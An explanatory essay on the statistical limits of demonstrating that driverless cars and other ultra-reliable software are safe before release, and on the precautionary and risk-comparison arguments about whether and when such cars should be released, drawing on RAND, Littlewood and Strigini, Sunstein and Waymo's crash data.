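Testing can't easily show that a particular set of versions fails independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once per 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once per 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once per 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a nine in ten chance of showing no joint failure. Experiments therefore cannot confirm independence in very reliable programs, though they can refute it in unreliable ones.

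Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proofs, good development practice and combinations of several kinds of evidence. Each can justify somewhat more confidence, but nowhere near the several orders of magnitude needed. They conclude that the problem lies "in the paucity of evidence" and that better statistical techniques will not solve it. A thousand hours of operation provide little information about events that happen once in a billion hours. Even if engineers built a system that met the requirement, they would not know it until people had used the system for a very long time.

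### From flight hours to road miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in 2016 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their benchmark was the record of American drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
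|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the distance required in the most favourable case, where nobody dies during the test.

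Estimating the rate takes much longer because the tester needs to count deaths. The relative uncertainty of a count x is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so reducing it to 20% requires counting 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive.

Sources give two figures for the number of miles needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure as 5 billion miles, while the summary table in the paper gives 11 billion. Both figures appear in the RAND report and in Kalra and Paddock's later journal article, and both are correct. They are calculated for different levels of statistical power, which is the chance that a car that really is 20% better will pass the test.

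Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and the better car would cause about 43 on average. The difference of 11 is just large enough to be significant at 95% confidence. But the car's actual count will be above its average about half the time, and the test will then fail to show the improvement, so its power is only 50%. Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles, over which the expected counts are about 124 and 99. The hundred cars would need 225 years for the shorter test and 518 for the longer one. A trade report, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the distance for the 225 years as 500 billion miles, evidently a misprint for 5 billion.

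*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that such models use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection has little force against these figures because the tests of improvement involve dozens of expected deaths, enough for a normal approximation to be reasonable, and the calculation of 275 million miles does not use one.

Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic. They treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They add in the journal article that developers will probably improve the cars during the many years of testing, which may increase the miles needed to prove their safety. Smaller improvements also take more miles to detect. A car only 5% better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles of testing.

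### The argument premise by premise

The three papers use different systems and different formulas, but they share one argument:

1. The acceptance criterion permits only a very low rate of harm, r.
2. The assessor's evidence about that rate comes from watching the system operate as it will in service.
3. A failure-free record of n units of exposure cannot justify an upper limit much below 1/n.
4. Before release, nobody can collect anything close to 1/r units of exposure.

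It follows that no record available before release can justify the limit r.

Society could choose a more lenient criterion, but there are reasons for the strict figures. Civil aviation usually requires no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board. For cars, the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is no stricter than the rate human drivers already achieve.

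If the failure rate is constant and testing is representative, the link between exposure and the upper limit on that rate is mathematical. Relaxing those assumptions usually makes the limit harder to establish. For instance, Butler and Finelli note that if the failure probability changes during a flight, engineers have to test each stage separately.

The number of miles a test can cover depends on money and fleet size. Ten thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But putting 10,000 unproven cars on public roads would already be a large deployment, and if they were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die during the test. Trained drivers on board could prevent some of those deaths, but the test would then measure the combined safety of car and driver.

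Most replies challenge the second premise by proposing some other source of evidence.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so counting crashes instead of deaths shortens the longest test in Kalra and Paddock's table from 11 billion miles to 65 million. Robotaxi fleets now collect crash data in service, but only after someone has decided to deploy the cars.

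To conclude anything about deaths, the assessor must assume that the car's crashes are about as deadly as those of human drivers. A car that crashes half as often but whose crashes are three times as likely to kill would cause 50% more deaths. The mix of crashes could easily differ, since a computer does not drive drunk but may fail to recognise a pedestrian and hit them without braking.

The assessor must also count the same kinds of crashes for automated cars and human drivers. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, but seven were too minor for California to require a report. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported too, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that raises the human rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. Using the wrong rate could make a car look twice as good or twice as bad. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at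 Waymo, add that public crash reports on automated vehicles lack the mileage needed to turn counts into rates.

Near misses are even more common, and engineers often measure them by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed. They can then use extreme value theory to fit a curve to the smallest recorded values and extend it to zero, where a collision occurs. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of such measures, describes how Anis and colleagues used this approach to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from automated vehicles' perception data.

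Extrapolating from near misses to crashes works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. A car that keeps a generous distance from everything it detects will have few near misses and may still hit a cyclist it does not detect. If the data come from the car's own sensors, the record will omit earlier times it passed close to cyclists without detecting them.

### Simulation

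Finding rare failures takes a lot of computing, even in a simulator that can run thousands of virtual cars at once without endangering anyone. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes four simulated encounters between two cars at an intersection. The researchers set the sensor noise high enough to produce a reasonable number of failures, and the failure rate ranged from 1 in 1,300 runs to 1 in 690,000. For the rarest type, collecting 1,028 failures took 707 million runs. The four sets of runs together took three weeks on a computer cluster.

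Importance sampling reduces the testing needed by making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting for the change. If a dangerous cut-in happens once per 10,000 miles in real traffic and the simulator produces one every 10 miles, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. If a situation x has probability P(x) in traffic and Q(x) in the simulator, a crash in that situation has weight P(x)/Q(x). The weighted total gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in traffic.

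In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a test on this principle. The test treats the automated car as a black box and places it among simulated drivers that behave mostly as real ones do but create dangerous situations more often. The researchers intend the test to measure the crash rate and reveal unknown unsafe scenarios. It could reveal some of these, because unexpected situations can emerge when many simulated drivers interact.

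The estimate is unbiased only relative to the traffic model that supplies P(x). If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low. If the model never produces a mattress falling from a van, no weighting can correct for this. The simulated sensors must also fail in the same conditions as the real ones, which is hard to check for conditions that nobody has recorded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic simulation needs accurate models of the physical environment and human behaviour.

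Littlewood and Strigini revisit their original argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works correctly and whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if each output was right, can be trusted. Their 1993 paper suggests allowing for such doubts cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. Under that rule, an assessor who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator is seriously wrong cannot claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, however many virtual miles the car has driven.

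Road tests also need an oracle, meaning a way to judge whether the system acted correctly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, and that reconstruction depends on a model too.

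### Concentrating on hard cases

Most miles on an empty motorway reveal little, so it seems wasteful to test on them. A tester could stage difficult situations instead.

To turn scenario test results into a crash rate, the tester needs to know how often each situation occurs in traffic. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) defines the crash rate as a sum weighted by the probability of each situation. Suppose a car fails in one of every 1,000 staged encounters with a swerving lorry. If lorries swerve like this once per 10,000 miles, the car fails once per 10 million miles. If they swerve once per million miles, it fails once per billion. If every failure killed someone, a car with this same test result would be about nine times as deadly as human drivers in the first case and about one-eleventh as deadly in the second.

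The same paper proposes measuring the range of dangerous scenarios without weighting them by probability, and argues that this gives nearly the same result when comparing two highly automated vehicles. That could help an engineer choose between designs, but it would not give an upper limit on the crash rate of either one.

Tests made up of hard cases also leave out ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This does not mean that ordinary driving is riskier per mile, since cars do far more of it. But a test that leaves it out can miss most of the crashes, so the tester has to assume that a car that handles difficult situations will also handle easy ones. That assumption is usually reasonable for a human driver, but it needs separate evidence for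 a neural network.

### Bringing in prior knowledge

Before engineers test a system, they know who built it, how it was built, and how similar products performed. A Bayesian assessor can combine this knowledge with the test record.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how strong the earlier belief would have to be. In their example, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving the next million. Before the test, one set of beliefs that leads to this conclusion already gave the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and another gave it 49.9%, so the test added almost nothing to the initial belief.

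This result depends on the choice of prior beliefs. A short test can be very informative for someone who thinks a program is either perfect or terrible. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance to perfection, 49% to one failure per 100 hours and 1% to one failure per 100,000 hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the highest failure rate is practically ruled out and confidence in perfection rises to 98%. But the probability of one failure per 100,000 hours also rises, from 1% to about 2%, because the test was too short to detect such a low rate. To claim an even lower failure rate, the assessor would need some other reason to dismiss that possibility. Perfection is also a much less plausible starting assumption for a learned component in open traffic than for a small program with a complete specification.

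A developer's past successes are only limited evidence that its next system will be acceptable. If a method has produced an acceptable system in all n attempts, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that probability is about 92%, which leaves one chance in twelve of an unacceptable system. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure the similarity between two software projects.

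*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) points to conservative Bayesian inference as a way to use prior evidence without overestimating safety. However, Salako and Muhammad find that records that count a classifier's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Prior knowledge can shorten a test considerably, but the assessor then has to defend both that knowledge and the way the test data were recorded.

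### Twenty years later

In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the basic message of their original paper was still valid. Some requirements had become even stricter: the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail on at most one demand in a billion, a hundred times less often than the system at the Sizewell B plant two decades earlier. The evidence had not improved to match. For instance, engineers used formal proofs more widely, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

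Other writers have commonly but wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could make a credible claim about software. They replied that they had never proposed one and that it was absurd to think the same limit applies to all systems. What an assessor can claim depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. An assessor can make a much stronger claim about a simple shutdown program than about a large air traffic control network.

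A revised version of the paper would put more emphasis on confidence. An assessor should state both the claimed failure rate and the probability that the claim is true, allowing for doubts about the evidence and the reasoning. The revision would also separate evidence that a program has no faults from evidence that it rarely fails. Good development practice mainly supports the claim that a program has no faults, but safety standards often treat it as though it established a particular failure rate.

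Some engineers had instead concluded from the argument that aviation authorities were right to certify software based on good practice, without a numerical failure rate, because nobody could demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. Others rejected any use of probability for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini replied that neither group could determine which practices give better assurance without asking how often the approved systems would have accidents, which is a question about probability.

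They saw three honest options when the available evidence cannot show that a system meets its requirement. Its owners can deploy it with only limited confidence that it does, decide not to deploy it, or set a less strict requirement, at least for its early years in service. They wrote that the last option is properly a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should disguise it by stretching the technical evidence.

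## Withholding release until a bound is shown

The simplest of the honest options Littlewood and Strigini named is to keep the system out of use until someone can bound its risk. Applied strictly, this rule would keep driverless cars off the road for decades. But the arguments for it are good, and anyone who prefers a more permissive rule has to answer them.

### The case for refusal

Regulators set numerical limits on many other risks. According to Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the US Food and Drug Administration has interpreted the law on food additives as banning carcinogens that pose a risk above one in a million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that toxicologists usually divide the acceptable dose for animals by 100 to set one for humans.

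Exempting software from such limits because its failures are hard to measure undermines the limits on everything else, since passengers face the total risk. Suppose engineers can show that an aircraft's hardware causes at most one catastrophe per billion hours, but can show only that its software causes at most one per 10,000 hours. The best limit they can justify for the whole aircraft is about one per 10,000 hours, however good the hardware is.

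There is also a moral argument for making the developer produce the evidence. The developer chooses to release the system and profits from it, while a pedestrian who may be hit by it does neither. If a system can stay in use until its critics prove it dangerous, a developer who expects to find dangers is better off not looking for them. Sachs argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that putting the burden of proof on firms gives them an incentive to research the risks of their products before harm occurs. In the past, regulators often ignored possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved the causal link. By the time scientists established it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

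According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the developer has to show safety to a certain threshold, whereas previously opponents had to show harm to a certain threshold. A bound at 95% confidence is one such threshold for safety. The encyclopedia calls it a common misconception that the developer must provide absolute proof.

The argument for withholding release is weaker when no developer can reach the threshold. A drug company can run a trial and learn how often common side effects occur. The maker of a driverless car cannot get comparable evidence about deaths, because test driving before release cannot bound how often they will occur. If neither a safe car nor a dangerous one can pass, the burden of proof becomes a ban on both. As Sunstein remarks, everything depends on what those who bear the burden must show.

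### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only precaution

Refusing to release a system until someone shows it to be safe is a strict form of the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a harm does not excuse failing to prevent it. The principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. By 2003, at least fourteen international documents contained versions of it that differ greatly in what they require.

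The weak version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration forbids governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Regulators who accept it may restrict a driverless car that nobody has proved dangerous, but they do not have to. Sunstein considers such versions sensible, even truisms, but still useful against people who demand certainty before acting.

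The strong version is in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which came from a meeting of scientists, officials and activists. It covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Several other versions fall between these two. The table shows Richard Stewart's classification, as reproduced by Sunstein, and adds what each version could mean for a driverless car.

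| Version | Rule | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | Regulators may restrict the car before anyone proves it dangerous |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which harm appears | Cap its speed well below the speed at which tests found failures |
| Best available technology | Require the best safeguards unless the proponent shows no appreciable risk | Require every proven sensor and backup |
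| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the proponent shows no appreciable risk | Keep the car off the road until its maker can bound the risk |

A third approach is strict only about catastrophes. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and co-authors reserve the principle for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves it unable to recover, such as human extinction. For such risks, they reject cost-benefit analysis and want near-certainty of safety before anyone acts.

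Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each of n independent exposures has probability p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% after 7,000 exposures and 95% after 30,000. Each exposure looks reasonable on its own, but the same reasoning would justify the next one. These figures assume the risk stays roughly constant. If it started at one in 10,000 and halved with every exposure, the total chance could never exceed one in 5,000.

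The same work also treats ruin as an infinite loss, so any nonzero probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. But if refusing a technology also carries some tiny chance of ruin, both options have infinite expected loss and the calculation cannot rank them. Taleb and co-authors reply that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived natural variation for billions of years. The decision then depends on how risks are classified, and reasonable people can disagree about that. *The Precautionary Principle*, for example, would severely restrict genetically modified crops but considers the possible harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited.

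This approach does not justify banning driverless cars. A faulty software update could endanger a whole fleet at once, which is worse than a single bad driver, but society could ground the fleet and recover. Some calls to halt frontier models rest on the claim that those models threaten ruin.

### Keeping the old system is also risky

The standard objection to the strong principle is that refusal can kill people too. Sunstein's best-known example is the drug lag. Strict testing before approval protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients may die waiting for good ones. Refusal can also lead people to adopt dangerous substitutes. Without nuclear power, a country may burn more coal, and a costly limit on arsenic in public water may lead households to use private wells that contain more of it. If a principle forbids every action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approval and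 refusal. Sunstein therefore objects that the strong principle leads "in no direction at all", which is different from saying that it is too cautious.

Sunstein attributes the principle's apparent clarity partly to loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. People also worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. And they can name the victims of a new machine but cannot identify the people it would have saved.

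Sachs denies that the strong principle ignores such trade-offs or demands the elimination of all risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more precise reply by Steel, who requires any version of the principle to be consistent, meaning that it must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. A ban on anything that might kill road users fails this test because human drivers kill road users every day. A ban may pass if it covers only new systems that could cause irreversible damage on a scale the present system does not threaten. Steel's reply therefore defends the principle better for catastrophes than for cars, where the old and new systems threaten the same kind of harm.

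### Choosing without probabilities

When the old and the new system can both kill, the decision maker has to compare them. Decision theorists use "uncertainty" for cases where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, and "ignorance" for cases where some of the outcomes are also unknown. Because some unsafe scenarios are unknown, engineers are ignorant of how a car might fail, but they know the outcomes that matter, which are more deaths or fewer. Rules for deciding under uncertainty can therefore help.

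This invented example covers ten years. The baseline results in 100 deaths a year. The new system would result in either 50 or 300 a year, and nobody knows which. Its owner can release it irrevocably, release it with the option to withdraw it after a year if it turns out to be bad, or wait a year. We assume for now that waiting reveals which number is correct. The entries are total deaths over the ten years.

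| Choice | If the new system costs 50 a year | If it costs 300 a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Release irrevocably | 500 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Release, withdraw after a year if bad | 500 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 550 | 1,000 | 50 |

Releasing a bad system and withdrawing it after a year results in 300 deaths in that year and 100 in each of the next nine, for a total of 1,200. Waiting a year to release a good system results in 100 deaths in the first year and 50 in each of the next nine, for a total of 550.

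Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Waiting and never releasing have the same worst case, 1,000 deaths, but waiting leads to a better outcome if the system is good, so waiting is the better choice.

Minimax regret also accounts for missed opportunities. An option's regret is how many more deaths it leads to than the best choice in hindsight. If the system is good, immediate release would have led to 500 deaths, so never releasing has a regret of 500. If it is bad, never releasing would have been best, so irrevocable release has a regret of 2,000. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again waiting.

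The two rules give different answers once waiting for the truth is no longer possible. Maximin then selects never releasing, which limits deaths to 1,000, while minimax regret selects revocable release, which limits regret to 200. Chisholm and Clarke think minimax regret better captures precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Hansson defends maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case.

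Maximin can be absurd as a general rule. If one option yields 7 or 6 units of benefit and another yields 15 or 5, it selects the first, giving up a possible 8 extra units to avoid a possible loss of one. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions: probabilities are unavailable or very insecure, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The case of cars does not meet the second condition, because the gain above the minimum is up to 500 lives. Anyone who objects to deaths caused by a machine must, to be consistent, also care about deaths it would prevent.

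Another approach is to calculate expected deaths for a range of reasonable priors. If p is the chance that the system is bad, the expected numbers are

irrevocable release: 500 + 2,500p

revocable release: 500 + 700p

waiting: 550 + 450p

Waiting is better than irrevocable release when p, the chance of a bad outcome, is above about 2.4% (2,050p > 50). It is better than revocable release only when p is above 20% (250p > 50). Being able to withdraw the system therefore raises the tolerable chance of a bad outcome about eightfold.

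Suppose experts can agree only that p lies between 5% and 30%. They can rule out irrevocable release, because waiting is better throughout that range. They cannot choose between waiting and revocable release, because which is better changes at 20%. An especially cautious assessor could compare the two at the most pessimistic prior, where waiting leads to 685 expected deaths and revocable release to 710, but that would let the most pessimistic experts decide.

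When there are more unknowns, analysts can extend this approach by computer. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes robust decision making, in which analysts test candidate strategies in hundreds of plausible futures and look for those that hold up in many of them, without first settling on one forecast.

### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of natural land, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, because the calculation ignores the chance to learn more before deciding.

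If p is 10% in the ten-year example, irrevocable release leads to 750 expected deaths and never releasing leads to 1,000, so a planner who considers only these two options will release. Waiting a year without learning anything and then releasing irrevocably would lead to 775 expected deaths, 25 more than releasing immediately. If the year reveals the truth, expected deaths fall to 595 because the planner can still act on it. The knowledge therefore prevents 180 expected deaths, more than the 25 added by the delay.

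In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) builds a narrower precautionary principle on this reasoning. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. He also proposes a separate principle of taking special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians tend to delay measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

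In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein distinguishes two kinds of irreversible harm, the loss of future flexibility and the loss of something distinctive, such as a part of nature that nothing can replace. Recalling a system preserves flexibility but doesn't bring back the people it has already killed, so if the system is bad, revocable release still leads to 200 more deaths than never releasing it.

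The value of being able to withdraw a system also depends on how quickly its owner notices the problem and acts. If withdrawal takes three months instead of a year, total deaths with a bad system are 1,050, and waiting is better only when p exceeds 50%. If it takes two years, the total rises to 1,400 and the threshold falls to about 11%. An operator that owns its robotaxis may be able to ground them within hours. A manufacturer that has sold cars to a million private owners will probably need longer, especially if some owners have come to depend on them.

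### When waiting teaches nothing

When harms are rare, a year without release often does not reveal whether the system is good, though the case for waiting has so far assumed that it does. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* describes a circular problem in which only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment with high confidence.

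The hundred-car test fleet that Kalra and Paddock considered would cover about 22 million miles in a year, which would provide little evidence about a system's death rate. Over that distance, a system with half the human death rate would cause 0.12 deaths on average, and one with three times the human rate would cause 0.72. The chance of a year without a death would be about 89% for the safer system and 49% for the more dangerous one. An assessor who began with a 20% chance that the system is the more dangerous one would still put that chance at 12% after a year without a death.

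If the year of waiting yields no information, waiting is never the best choice in the example. Waiting and then releasing revocably leads to 550 + 650p expected deaths, which is more than the 500 + 700p from immediate revocable release for every p below 1. The delay results in 50 more deaths if the system is good and only postpones the harm if it is bad. The serious alternative to release is then permanent refusal, which beats revocable release only when p exceeds about 71% but beats irrevocable release when p exceeds 20%.

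Partial knowledge gives results in between. If there is a one-in-four chance of learning the truth during the year, and the owner otherwise releases the system revocably, waiting is better only when p exceeds 50%.

Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn from it and what result would change the decision. A good answer might be that engineers will finish checking a simulator or repair a weakness they have already found. Another country may also release a similar system and publish its accident record, though not every country can wait for another to go first. If there is no feasible way to prove a system safe, delaying release "until the system is proven safe" is a permanent refusal, and those who propose it need to justify refusing permanently.

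Nidhi Kalra drew the opposite conclusion for driverless cars in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Kalra argued that regulators would have to find other ways to estimate safety, but that "widespread deployment will be the true test" and standards that are too strict might prevent it. Kalra is right that the data will come from deployment, but this does not show that the first cars are safe enough to be deployed to collect it.

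### The lives lost by waiting for near-perfect cars

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, which Kalra and David Groves published in 2017, estimates how many lives could be lost by waiting. It compares a policy of allowing automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves calculated road deaths in 500 simulated futures, varying how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. They did not try to predict which future would occur.

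Over the long term, the stricter policies did not save more lives than the permissive policy in any of the futures. Deaths were similar only when cars improved quickly without widespread use, which the researchers considered implausible. In the worst case, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. The short-term results were slightly less uniform. According to the report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives over time* (2017), the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions.

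RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the difference with two American futures:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

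In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before they go on sale in the late-release scenario. People adopt the near-perfect cars in the late-release scenario faster, but not fast enough to make up for the twenty-year delay. The scenarios are illustrations, and no such car went on sale in 2020.

Much of the result follows from assuming that a car that is 10% safer saves lives from its first mile and that the cars improve faster when more people use them. The second assumption is plausible for learned systems, which developers can retrain on what the fleet encounters, but the study takes the rate of improvement as an input rather than measuring it. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

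Kalra and Groves suspect that the best requirement for release lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. They do not recommend release at the first sign of an advantage, because a crash caused by even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stops the industry. Stopping it might lead to more deaths than any other outcome.

The study assumes that everyone knows how safe the cars are at release, and this is the assumption that matters most when the risk can't be bounded. The model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), lists initial safety as one of the values the user enters. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* also criticises the study for treating safety at release as perfectly characterised. Kalra acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling whether a car has reached a given level of safety. By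 the earlier RAND figures, demonstrating a 10% improvement in the death rate would take between 11 billion and 215 billion miles of driving. The study therefore shows that withholding a car known to be slightly better than human drivers does harm, but it can't show what to do with a car that may be slightly better or much worse.

The simulations leave out one advantage of the stricter policies, which is that a larger safety margin protects the public if the safety estimate is wrong. If engineers estimate that a car is 10% safer than human drivers, a true death rate about 11% above the estimate would cancel the benefit. If they estimate that it is 75% safer, the true rate would have to be four times the estimate to do so. In RAND's example, however, reaching the larger margin takes another twenty years of human driving.

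## Releasing when the system beats what it replaces

An assessor who cannot bound a system's risk may still be able to show that it is lower than a risk people already take. The principle of positive risk balance makes this the condition for release. Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough for outsiders to check part of the comparison with human drivers.

### The case for comparing

Governments permit human driving although it kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. If a driverless car would do less harm on the same trips, a government that bans it for safety's sake chooses the more dangerous option. Jonathan Adkins heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices. In its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

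"Accepting" is a little strong, since the same governments prosecute drunk drivers and spend money on safer junctions. But the argument requires only that human driving will continue if self-driving cars are kept off the road.

Showing that a system is safer than what it replaces can also require less evidence than showing that it meets an absolute limit. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in some region, and the evidence indicates that the new system would cause between 10 and 60. Any figure in that range would be an improvement, so the comparison doesn't require a more precise estimate.

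The rule becomes ambiguous when the range extends past the baseline. Suppose a system has an 85% chance of causing 50 deaths a year and a 15% chance of causing 300. The expected number is 87.5, so a regulator who compares expected harm would release the system, but one who wants 95% confidence that it beats human drivers would not. The stricter form of positive risk balance therefore still requires a bound on risk, though the bound need be no lower than the baseline.

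### What the laws compare with

Several official bodies have adopted the comparison, but they use different human drivers as the benchmark. In 2017 the ethics commission on automated driving set up by Germany's transport ministry concluded that licensing such systems is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a result it called a positive balance of risks. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer with them than without them.

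The European rules on type approval require an automated vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk. They compare it with a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle" (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*). United Nations Regulation 157 requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Engineers can check this one situation at a time by asking whether a competent human driver would have avoided the collision. A car that causes one crash such a driver would have avoided breaks this rule, even if it prevents a hundred others.

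A regulator can test the German condition by counting crashes once cars are in use. A careful driver's crash rate is harder to find, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe an attempt by Tejada and colleagues to measure competence directly. Expert assessors rate people's driving, and the researchers turn the ratings into acceptable ranges of behaviour. Their trial covers only the distance drivers keep from the car ahead on a highway.

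### Two counts of the same fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own count, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of 1,024) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

The human figures come from police reports and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, and cover passenger vehicles on surface streets. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, describe an earlier version of the comparison at 56.7 million miles. Two adjustments raise or lower the benchmark:

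- Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction the rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The figures for serious injuries do not include the correction.
- Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

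Both sides of the comparison count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's record measures how often each car is in a crash, so comparing it with the number of crashes per mile for human drivers would make an average fleet look twice as dangerous as they are.

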